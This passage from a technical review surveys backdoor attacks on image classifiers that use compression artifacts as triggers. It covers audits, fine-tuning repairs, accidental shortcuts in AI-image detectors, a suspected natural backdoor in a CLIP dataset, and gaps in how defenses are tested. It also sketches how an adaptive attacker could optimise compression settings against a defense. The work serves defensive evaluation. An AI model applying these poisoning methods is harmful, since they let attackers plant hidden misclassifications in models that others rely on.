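Attackers can also narrow the trigger, as Liu and colleagues did with the "precision mode" of their low-pass attack. A compression attacker might do the same by adding correctly labeled pictures at nearby quality factors. Testing every quality from 1 to 100 would take only 100,000 queries, but JPEG encoders can also use custom quantization tables, and there are too many possible tables to test them all.

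An auditor with access to the parameters could search the tables instead, using the method by which Duan and colleagues learned theirs. The auditor would keep the model fixed and look for the tables q that solve

min over q of Σᵢ L(f(B_q(xᵢ)), t) + λ‖q‖

for each class t, where B_q is compression with those tables and the second term penalizes coarse steps. A class that the auditor could reach with much finer steps than the others would be suspicious. This would be Neural Cleanse with compression in place of a patch, and it too is an untested idea.

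Software can't reproduce every artifact. Guo and Qian tied a backdoor to one model of phone, and an auditor would need photographs from that model to find it. An auditor who photographed the same objects with nine other phones would see no problem.

### Fine-tuning on compressed copies

If the audit finds a response to compression, the buyer could use the same copies to train it away. For each trusted picture x with correct label y, the buyer would fine-tune the model to minimize

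L(f(x), y) + L(f(C(x)), y),

where C applies a codec and quality factor chosen at random each time. The JPEG-conditioned attack minimizes almost the same expression, with the attacker's label t in the second term. The repair puts the correct label back.

This should work better than I-BAU on a backdoor that the audit can activate, because the buyer trains on the trigger itself and the loss is large at the start. If the model gives the true label of a compressed image of a truck a probability of 0.1%, the loss for that image is about 6.9, compared with 0.01 for an image it classifies correctly with 99% confidence. The buyer also has an advantage over someone who uses random compression during the original training, because the buyer's data contains no poisoned images from which the model could relearn the backdoor.

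However, a thousand pictures is a small training set, and a large network might memorize their correct labels, so the buyer could fine-tune on 800 and keep 200 for testing. About 180 of those 200 would be outside the target class. If the model gave none of them the attacker's label after compression, the ASR at that setting would probably be below about 1.7%. The buyer should also test a codec that was not used in the repair, because a model fine-tuned only on JPEG copies might still respond to WebP, particularly if the attacker used WebP for the original trigger.

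Correct labels for the trusted pictures help, but the buyer may not need them. A traffic-sign model with the JPEG-conditioned backdoor classifies more than 99% of uncompressed signs correctly, so the buyer could use its predictions on the originals as labels for the compressed copies.

The limited search found no published test of this repair either. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tried feature shift tuning, a 2023 fine-tuning method, against their compression-adapted attack. The method trains on clean images while pushing the last layer's weights away from their original values. Li and colleagues call fine-tuning a promising defense in this setting. They also found that two purifiers, SampDetox and ZIP, had little effect on the attack.

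This difference matters for backdoors that pass the audit. A model with the secret-mark backdoor already classifies ordinary compressed copies correctly, so fine-tuning on those copies leaves almost no error to correct and probably doesn't remove the backdoor. Feature shift tuning changes the last layer whether or not the defender has found the trigger, so it might weaken a backdoor that the audit missed. The result on one attack doesn't establish that it would.

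Fine-tuning also has risks. Abbasi and colleagues cite backdoors that survived it. Duan and colleagues mention a "hibernated" backdoor, published in 2022, that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. A buyer who fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the full audit afterwards, even if the model passed before.

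## Can a defense tell a planted artifact from an innocent one?

An audit with compressed copies can show that a model responds to compression, but not why. An attacker may have planted the response, or the training data may have linked compression to a label by accident. Suppose a hospital gets scans of healthy patients from an archive of lossless files and scans of sick patients from an archive of JPEGs. A network trained on both could learn that compression means "sick", and compressing a healthy patient's scan would then change the predicted label to "sick", just as a planted trigger would.

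### Detectors that learned the file format

The best-documented accidents of this kind involve programs that judge whether an image is a photograph or AI-generated. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset for training such detectors. Its real images are ImageNet photographs, most of them JPEG files at a quality factor of 96. Its generated images come from eight generators and are lossless PNG files. Grommelt and colleagues found a similar mismatch in five other datasets.

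They trained a separate ResNet-50 detector for each generator and then compressed the generated test images. Even at quality 95, the detectors called many of these images real. This did not prove that they had learned to recognize JPEG, because compression might also have erased the generators' own traces. Grommelt and colleagues therefore ran a second test on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no generator traces to erase. The detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly called these shares of the photographs real:

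| Uncompressed | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 100% |

JPEG compression alone made the detectors more likely to classify an image as real. The detector trained on images from the generator BigGAN classified every image as real after compression at quality 95. Anyone could exploit this by saving a generated image as a JPEG, which has the same effect as a backdoor with "real" as its target class.

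To remove the link, Grommelt and colleagues kept only real images with a quality factor of 96 and compressed an equal number of generated images at the same setting. They then retrained the detectors and tested them on all eight generators. These are the average accuracies in percent, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Compression of test images | Original training data | Matched compression |
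|---|---|---|
| Quality 95 | 53.91 | 67.17 |
| Quality 80 | 50.62 | 59.37 |
| Quality 60 | 50.58 | 55.07 |

Matching compression helped most against mild compression but only slightly improved how well the detectors recognized images from unfamiliar generators. The improvement was larger, from 71.68% to 82.74%, when Grommelt and colleagues also matched image sizes. Each generator produces images of a fixed size, while photographs vary, so size had been a second shortcut. The researchers also changed the cropping and balanced the images' subjects in this experiment, so matching sizes may not account for the whole gain.

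#### What later studies found

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. They trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images, and varied only the compression. They then measured how far compression shifted each detector's score:

shift = C(T(x)) − C(x).

C is the probability that the detector assigns to "generated", and T is JPEG compression. A negative shift therefore means that compression makes an image look more real to the detector. The table gives averages over a range of quality factors:

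| Compression during training | Shift, real images | Shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, at random quality | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Real images only, at quality 80 | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Generated images only, at quality 80 | +0.624 | +0.252 |

Compression moved the first detector's scores slightly toward the middle for both kinds of image, as expected if compression hides some evidence. For each of the other two, it pushed both kinds of image toward the same answer, which Ricker and colleagues call bias. A standard robustness test, which compresses all test images equally and records accuracy, would give these two detectors very similar results even though they are biased toward opposite answers. Ricker and colleagues applied their method to six published detectors and found that common image processing strongly biased several of them.

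A shortcut can remain even when both classes use the same file format. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 2,000 faces, half of them generated, all JPEGs of the same size. The JPEG settings still differed so much between the two classes that the file headers alone were enough to separate them.

The mismatch can also distort tests of detectors that need no training. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to improve when the test images were compressed. The real images in GenImage were already JPEGs, so compressing them again degraded them less than the generated ones. Correcting for this changed the apparent effect of compression but not which generators were easiest to detect.

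Some recent work controls for the problem. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image as a JPEG with identical quantization tables. This makes the last compression step the same for both classes, although photographs that were already JPEGs have been compressed twice. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still compares JPEG photographs with generated PNG files in its main experiments, but it also retrains its detector on PNG files alone. The retrained detector still performs well on both PNG and JPEG test images, so it probably does not depend on the file format.

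### Backdoors in models that nobody attacked

Ordinary classifiers can also have weaknesses that work like backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a study from Purdue and Rutgers universities, examined 56 downloaded models with no known poisoning: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and 2 models that analyze program code. It found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

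For image classifiers, they searched for an alteration g that changes most predictions to a chosen class t without changing the image too much:

Σᵢ [L(f(g(xᵢ)), t) + λ · k · (d(g(xᵢ), xᵢ)/β)ᵇ].

Here d measures how much g changes the image, β is the largest change allowed, and the constants λ, k and b make the penalty rise steeply near that limit. They set the limit so that a natural trigger could not be larger than a planted trigger of the same type. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 93.82% of the validation images to one class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the image.

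Three scanners built for planted backdoors found far fewer natural ones. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS 53 and DualTanh 65. The gap is partly due to scope, since all the backdoors they found were patches, while the new search also covered warping, blended patterns, color filters and other changes. The comparison shows that natural backdoors take many forms, but not that the new search is five times better at finding patches.

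The training data seem to be the main cause. Triggers constructed using three CIFAR-10 models also worked on other models trained on the same data, mostly with an attack success rate above 70%. The models had probably learned the same accidental patterns.

None of the searches looked for a compression trigger. The closest one looked for a fixed change to an image's frequency components and reached an average ASR of 89.40% on 20 models, mainly by altering fine detail. A search for slight warping averaged only 31.50% on the CIFAR-10 models, which the researchers suggest is because such warps do not occur in the real world. Compression is common in real images, so by the same reasoning a natural compression backdoor is more likely than a warping one, though this is a guess.

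These results make a scanner's alarm harder to interpret. If a buyer finds a small patch that makes the classifier output one label, the classifier has a real weakness, but the patch is not evidence that someone planted the weakness.

#### The birthday cake in a public dataset

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images. The paper studies CLIP, which trains a network to match images with captions. The network can then classify an image by choosing the best-fitting caption.

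They ranked the images by how isolated their features were from those of their neighbors, and inspected the most isolated ones by hand. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". Others were similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same odd caption about candles "in the form of number icon". The cake appeared 798 times, in about 0.03% of the dataset.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the cake had become a trigger by adapting Neural Cleanse to find a pattern that made their CLIP model choose the cake caption. When they added this pattern to ImageNet pictures, the attack success rate was 92.38%. With a pattern found for a public OpenCLIP model, it was 98.92%.

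These high numbers are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they seem. The search started from a picture of the cake, with a mask that covered the entire test image. If much of the cake remained visible in the final pattern, a caption about a birthday cake would be reasonable. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran the search twice for "great white shark", starting from random pixels rather than a picture of a shark. The patterns reached an ASR of only 45.37% and 13.09%. The higher ASR for the cake could therefore be due to the repeated cake images, the better starting point, or both.

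The count of 798 is for CC3M, but the OpenCLIP model was also trained on CC12M, a larger collection. Repeated images with one caption could plausibly create a strong shortcut, but the experiment does not prove that they created this one. The suspected trigger is also an object, so the case provides no direct evidence about compression.

A method for finding poisoned images can flag innocent ones for the same reason. Huang and colleagues planted a patch trigger in CC3M, then removed the 10% most unusual images and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. A defender who removes those images doesn't need to decide whether each one was malicious or merely broken.

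### Why the data cannot reveal intent

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. In one of their examples, they pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other animals in hats as cats. But a dataset might also contain many cats in hats because people like to photograph them that way. In another example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet label it "tennis ball".

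Planted and innocent artifacts can match even more closely when the artifact is compression. In the clean-label version of the plain compression attack, the attacker may compress every image in the target class. GenImage has the same pattern, because all its real images are compressed and none of its generated images are. If an attacker had produced the same files on purpose, any method that examined only the files would have to give the same result in both cases.

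Khaddaj and colleagues point out that existing defenses all rely on assumptions, stated or unstated. Some assume that poisoned images have unusual features, and others that the trigger is small. A defense can fail when its assumption is false, as Neural Cleanse did on triggers that cover the whole image.

#### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature found in the same number of images. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a feature when k of its training images have that feature. The output is the margin by which the model favors the image's given label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more training image:

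s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k).

Suppose p images carry the trigger, and each test model trains on a random share α of the data, so that it sees about αp of them. The assumption is that, for some positive gap δ,

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for every other feature present in p images. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some other feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defense has no reason to look for the planted one first.

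They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight sets of poisoned data, and trained 100,000 models for each. From these models they estimated how every training image affects the output on every other image, then searched for the group whose members most strengthen one another. In seven tests, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the remaining test, the AUROC was 0.609. That dataset had so many poisoned images that a random half of them taught the backdoor completely, so adding one more made no difference. When each model trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the AUROC rose to 0.993.

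Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images to 83–85% in all eight tests. Accuracy on clean images fell from 86–87% to 83–85%. The defense worked well, but it required training 100,000 models to check one dataset, which few organizations could do.

#### Does compression meet the assumption?

None of the eight tests used compression, but the assumption probably holds for compression attacks that use few poisoned images. The attack of Yang and colleagues can work on CIFAR-10 with only about 50, so each image must have a large effect.

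The method may fail when the attacker poisons many images. If 2,500 are poisoned, a random half of the training set contains about 1,250 of them, many more than the network needs to learn the backdoor. Reducing that to about 50 would require training each model on 2% of the data, or 1,000 images, which is too few for a good CIFAR-10 classifier. The method might still work, because it succeeded in one test that also had a 5% poisoning rate and used random halves.

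The assumption could also fail if many clean images in every class are already compressed, because compression is then a weak feature. This would probably weaken the attack too.

Even when the assumption holds, it does not reveal intent. An innocent compression shortcut can be as strong as a planted one, and nothing in the method would distinguish the two. Khaddaj and colleagues allow for this, since they aim to find the most exploitable feature.

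Examining the finished model cannot always settle the question either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that an attacker who controls training can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. It also notes that this type of planted backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone may be able to exploit a natural weakness. The secret mark in one version of the JPEG-conditioned attack also restricts who can use the backdoor, but in a much simpler way.

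### When intent does not matter

A defender often doesn't need to know why a model responds to compression. An object classifier should recognize a cow whether or not someone has compressed the picture, as Ricker and colleagues note, provided that the content remains clear. The defender can therefore require

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every mild compression setting T, and treat any systematic violation as a fault. This is consistent with the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues. The defender still makes an assumption, but it comes from the purpose of the classifier and not from a guess about what an attacker would do.

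Defenders can standardize the training set, audit a model with compressed copies and fine-tune it on those copies without knowing whether an attacker created the link between an artifact and a class. Grommelt and colleagues weakened an accidental link by matching compression across classes, much as a defender would against the plain compression attack. The Purdue and Rutgers researchers retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on triggers that they generated during training. This cut the attack success rate of its natural patch backdoor, which no attacker had planted, from 94.99% to 26.93% and lowered accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%.

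The requirement covers only the artifacts the defender thinks to name. For example, matching compression in GenImage did not remove the difference in image size. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that detectors can still learn unknown shortcuts after researchers have removed the known ones.

Intent also affects what the defender should do next. Someone who accidentally mixed two archives probably has not hidden a second trigger elsewhere in the data, but an attacker might have. If the suspicious images all come from one contributor, removing the compression shortcut is not enough reason to trust their other files.

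### When the artifact is evidence

Some classifiers are supposed to use traces that an object classifier should ignore. A detector of generated images has to rely on faint marks left by a camera or a generator, because the visible content may not show whether an image is generated. Compression can damage those marks, so the defender can't expect the detector's answer to stay the same at every compression setting. The defender can still require that compression not bias the detector toward one answer, and the score shifts of Ricker and colleagues measure that bias directly.

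Purification is a particularly poor fit for such a detector. Blurring a picture can remove the evidence the detector needs. A diffusion model or super-resolution network adds generated detail, so the detector might reasonably label a purified photograph "generated".

Camera identification depends on the artifacts that a camera leaves in its images. As a step toward their backdoored classifier, Guo and Qian trained a network to recognize one phone, and that network would be a legitimate tool for a forensic analyst. The fingerprint that triggers their backdoor is therefore correct evidence when the task is to identify the camera.

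JPEG settings can help identify the camera that took a photograph, but they can also come from an app that re-saved it. A defender who wants the classifier to rely on the camera could train it on photographs from every phone, with each phone's photographs saved at the same range of settings. To test the classifier, the defender could apply the same mild compression to new photographs from all the phones. If this changed most of the predicted labels to the same phone, the classifier would be using compression in a way that the task does not justify.

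The hardest case is a classifier that detects whether someone has re-saved a photograph. Compression should change its answer, so a large shift toward "re-saved" is correct, and standardizing the training set would erase what the classifier needs to learn. An attacker could poison the data so that files with one quantization table always count as "original". A clean dataset might show the same pattern if one camera uses that table and nobody has edited its photographs. The defender can test the rule by re-saving some trusted photographs with that table, because the correct answer for those files is "re-saved".

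## How well have defenses been tested against artifact triggers?

Researchers have tested at least one defense from every family against an artifact trigger, but most of these tests used compression or color quantization. In the table below, "tested" means someone tried a defense from that family on that kind of trigger, whether or not the defense worked. "Relative" means they used a similar trigger instead. JPEG, learned codecs and color quantization count as relatives of one another because all three leave rounding errors, and a drawn low-frequency pattern counts as a relative of blur.

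| Defense family | JPEG or WebP | Learned codecs | Color quantization | Camera fingerprints | Blur or resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | Tested | Tested | Tested | None found | Relative |
| Dataset standardization | Tested | Tested | Tested | None found | None found |
| Finding poisoned images | Relative | Tested | Relative | None found | Relative |
| Detecting triggered inputs | Tested | Tested | Relative | None found | Relative |
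| Scanning models | Tested | Relative | Tested | None found | Relative |
| Repairing models | Tested | Tested | Relative | None found | None found |

The table covers the three compression attacks and the defense papers from the preceding sections. It leaves out any tests in the papers that introduced the color, camera and low-pass attacks, so "none found" does not mean that no test exists.

Some "tested" entries rest on little evidence. All of those for learned codecs come from the compression-adapted attack, whose trigger is an uneven spread of detail. Those tests do not cover backdoors triggered by a learned codec's ordinary traces. The entry for standardization against JPEG is based on one learned codec and two datasets. For color quantization, the only standardization tested was a shared codec, and nobody tried reducing the colors of every training picture. The entry on detecting JPEG-triggered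 inputs covers STRIP and heat maps, but there are no results for newer detectors such as TeCo.

### Who chose the defenses

Most results on compression come from researchers presenting an attack. Someone who wants to show that an attack is strong has little reason to search for the settings at which a defense would stop it.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested the attack against fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Grad-CAM heat maps, all at least four years old by then. They claim in their introduction that the attack can bypass most existing defenses, but their evidence better supports their later, narrower claim that it resists some popular ones.

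The abstract of *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* also claims that the attack resists existing defenses. The paper's tests include newer repair methods but assume the user doesn't have the training data, so they can't show how well searching or re-encoding that data would work against a JPEG trigger.

Li and colleagues tested the widest range of defenses, including two diffusion purifiers, a recent fine-tuning method and a frequency detector of their own. They did not try spectral signatures, activation clustering or anti-backdoor learning, even though their attacker supplies a dataset that a defender could search for poisoned images. They propose no dedicated defense and list detection and mitigation as future work. They planned to release their code but had not done so with the paper, which makes it harder for others to test a defense against the same attack.

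### What the defense papers test

Defense papers have the opposite gap. Lite-BD and DFBScanner, both from 2026, each tested against ten main attacks, including the color-quantization attack BppAttack. SemPurify tested against five attacks on classifiers, and TRIM tested against eight types of trigger plus a pair of triggers in one picture. Neither SemPurify's list nor TRIM's includes an artifact trigger, and none of the four papers' lists includes compression.

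Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify against five attacks chosen to represent three groups: patches, added patterns and warping. Compression fits none of these groups well, because it mainly removes detail. Purifiers had little effect on an attack by Li and colleagues, who suspect a related cause, that the attack adds no noise for a purifier to remove. A seemingly varied set of attacks can therefore be poor evidence of how well a defense handles compression.

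Compression triggers are easy to include in tests of defenses, since the plain compression attack only requires re-saving files. Until tests routinely include them, anyone using a shared benchmark such as BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defenses, should check that its attack list covers compression before applying its rankings to such triggers.

Details of the setup can reverse a test's result, so naming the attack is not enough. Two papers tested the purifier ZIP on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, the standard patch attack. Miah and Bi used a 6 by 6 pixel patch and found that ZIP left the attack success rate at 100%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a 3 by 3 patch and measured 5.56%, which rose to 39.12% with a 7 by 7 patch. The studies also used different classifiers, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels wide, so patch size may not explain the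 whole difference. A compression attack has even more settings to specify, including the codec, the quality factor and the size of the image when the attacker compresses it.

A test also needs an attack that works before the defense is applied. In the ImageNet-10 experiments on TRIM, the "dynamic" attack had an ASR of only 10.46% with no defense, about chance level for ten classes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy still included it in their averages. Leaving it out would change TRIM's average only slightly, but would raise ShrinkPad's average ASR from 38.39% to 45.47%.

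### Small pictures with a simple history

Li and colleagues resized every picture to 64 by 64 pixels and treated the result as uncompressed. This gave them a controlled comparison, but the resizing probably removed much of the trace of earlier compression in the CelebA photographs. They also enlarged some traffic sign images to 2K resolution to time the encoder, which took 0.508 seconds with the attack and 0.502 without it, but they did not report the attack success rate at that size.

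The attack's performance on full-size photographs is hard to predict. On a 64-pixel picture, each square of the 8 by 8 checkerboard is 8 pixels wide, the size of one JPEG block. On a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, each square would be 128 pixels wide, and larger squares should survive recompression better. But a classifier that takes 224-pixel inputs would first shrink the photograph by a factor of about 4.6, discarding the finest detail in every square, where the squares differ most.

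Three of the four datasets Yang and colleagues used also lack a normal compression history. They treated MNIST and CIFAR-10 as PNG files, and the traffic signs come in PPM, another lossless format. On these datasets, a network only has to learn whether a picture has been through lossy compression. That makes the attack look stronger than it might be on web photographs, most of which already have compression traces. It would also make a defense that looks for compressed files seem more effective, since every compressed file in such a dataset is poisoned. CelebA is a more realistic test, and the attack still reached 100% there, but all its original files share one format.

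Some evidence from larger photographs suggests that defenses can fail when a trigger varies naturally. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used objects such as sunglasses and a bandana as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, at 224 by 224 pixels. When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the seven objects gave an ASR of at least 98% on one network. The seventh, earrings, reached only 69% because the network relied less on the edge of the face.

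Wenger and colleagues found that spectral signatures, activation clustering, Neural Cleanse and STRIP all performed worse than expected when the triggers were objects such as sunglasses. They attribute this to the defenses' assumption that poisoned and clean images produce different behavior inside the network, which did not hold for these triggers. The result does not transfer directly to compression, because sunglasses are visible and the poisoning rate was far higher than the 1% or less that can be enough for a compression trigger. It still shows that a defense's success against small digital patches is a poor guide to how well it will work against other triggers.

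### Vision-language models and object detectors

For models other than ordinary classifiers, the evidence here covers only triggers related to artifacts of ordinary image handling, not the artifacts themselves. Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on CLIP, which matches images with text, against an attack called BadCLIP that learns a faint pattern as its trigger. They also tested it on a network that enlarges images.

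A compression trigger could plausibly work in CLIP's training data, with an attacker's caption in place of a label. Accidental links between compression and captions may also be more common there than links between compression and labels in a labeled dataset. For example, a shopping site may save all its pictures at one compression setting and write all its captions in one style. A defender would then find many links that no attacker planted.

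Object detectors raise other problems because they return a list of objects and their positions instead of one label. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defenses for whole-image classifiers won't necessarily work on detectors. Attack success also needs a different measure, such as the share of triggered pictures in which the detector misses a person. The compression-adapted attack might suit this task because it controls where detail is lost. An attacker could try to hide one car by unevenly encoding only the area around it, and a test that compresses the whole picture might not reveal the backdoor.

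A learned codec can itself contain a backdoor. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) describes an attack that slightly changes the codec's encoder so that images with an added trigger come out damaged or mislead a program that uses them later. The targets include face recognition and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. This attack is only related to artifact triggers, since the codec's errors are its result and not its trigger. It still matters to anyone who standardizes a dataset with a downloaded codec, because they have to trust that model too.

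### Attackers who know the defense

Few of these tests include an adaptive attacker. The TeCo and DFBScanner papers include attempts to defeat their own methods, but not with compression triggers. Xue and colleagues prepared drawn triggers for JPEG compression, and the codec backdoor's developers changed their training procedure after testing how well image preprocessing stopped the attack. In both cases the attacker controlled the model's training.

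The compression-adapted attack comes closest to an adaptive compression trigger. Li and colleagues designed it to survive a codec applied to both clean and poisoned images, but their attacker runs that codec. None of these studies tests the case where the defender chooses the encoder and the attacker then searches for a compression setting that leaves a usable trace.

Li and colleagues do provide a method that such an attacker could borrow. To prepare the Narcissus pattern for a learned codec, they placed a copy of the codec between the triggered picture and a stand-in classifier. They kept both fixed and adjusted only the pattern. An attacker could put a copy of the defense in the same place. With q for the attacker's compression settings, D for a random version of the defense and f for a stand-in backdoored classifier, the goal would be

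min over q of average over D of Σᵢ L(f(D(T_q(xᵢ))), t).

The average matters when the defense makes random choices, such as how far to shrink the picture. The attacker would also have to retrain f periodically, because the victim's network learns from the poisoned images that the current settings produce. In a simpler attack, the attacker could train 18 small models, one for each combination of nine quality factors and two codecs, and keep the setting with the highest ASR after the defense.

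### An experiment to fill the largest gap

The largest gap is the lack of a test that compares several families of defenses against the same compression triggers on realistic photographs. The design below is a proposal, and its sizes are suggestions.

It would start with 50,000 photographs in ten classes, at least 1,000 pixels wide. Some would be lossless, and the rest would be JPEG and WebP files from several encoders at a range of qualities. The experimenters would assign these histories at random within each class, so that compression does not predict the label. They would then make five training sets:

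| Training set | Change to the photographs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | All correct |
| Innocent bias | One class gets more JPEG files than the others | All correct |
| Plain compression, dirty-label | An extra JPEG pass on 500 pictures from other classes | Changed to the target class |
| Plain compression, clean-label | An extra JPEG pass on 500 pictures of the target class | All correct |
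| Compression-adapted | Uneven encoding of 500 pictures from other classes | Changed to the target class |

The innocent set is a control. A defense that reports an attack there has raised a false alarm about intent, even if it has found a real fault in the model. Experimenters should therefore score detection and repair separately, and check whether compression still changes the model's predictions after the repair.

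At test time, the experimenters would use each photograph in its original form, with the attacker's exact trigger, compressed with the same codec at other quality settings, and compressed with a codec that the defense was not tuned on. As in the audit of finished models, they would compress some copies before shrinking them to the network's input size and others afterwards.

For triggered pictures from outside the target class, the ASR, the share labeled correctly and the share given some other wrong label should add up to 100%. Reporting only the ASR would hide cases like ShrinkPad on traffic signs, where the ASR was low but the classifier was nearly useless.

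Evaluations should report clean accuracy and false-alarm rates separately for each file history. Suppose a detector flags 10% of clean JPEG files and no lossless ones. Its false-alarm rate would be zero on a lossless test set but 9.5% on a website where 95% of uploads are JPEG files and the rest are lossless. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend reporting the delay that a defense adds.

Training five networks with different random seeds on each set would take 25 runs. Methods that purify inputs, detect triggers or inspect finished models could all use the same 25 networks. Each defense that changes the data or the training would need 25 more, so three such defenses would bring the total to 100. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used five seeds for TRIM's main results, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 typically varied by about half a percentage point. Results for compression triggers may vary more, so the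 experimenters should publish the spread as well as the average.

The adaptive round would come last. The attacker would get the defense's code and a fixed budget, such as the 18 small models above, and could change the codec, the quality factor or the checkerboard but not the number of poisoned images. The experimenters would then repeat the main test with the attacker's best setting and new random seeds. New seeds matter because the best of 18 trials will look somewhat better than it really is.
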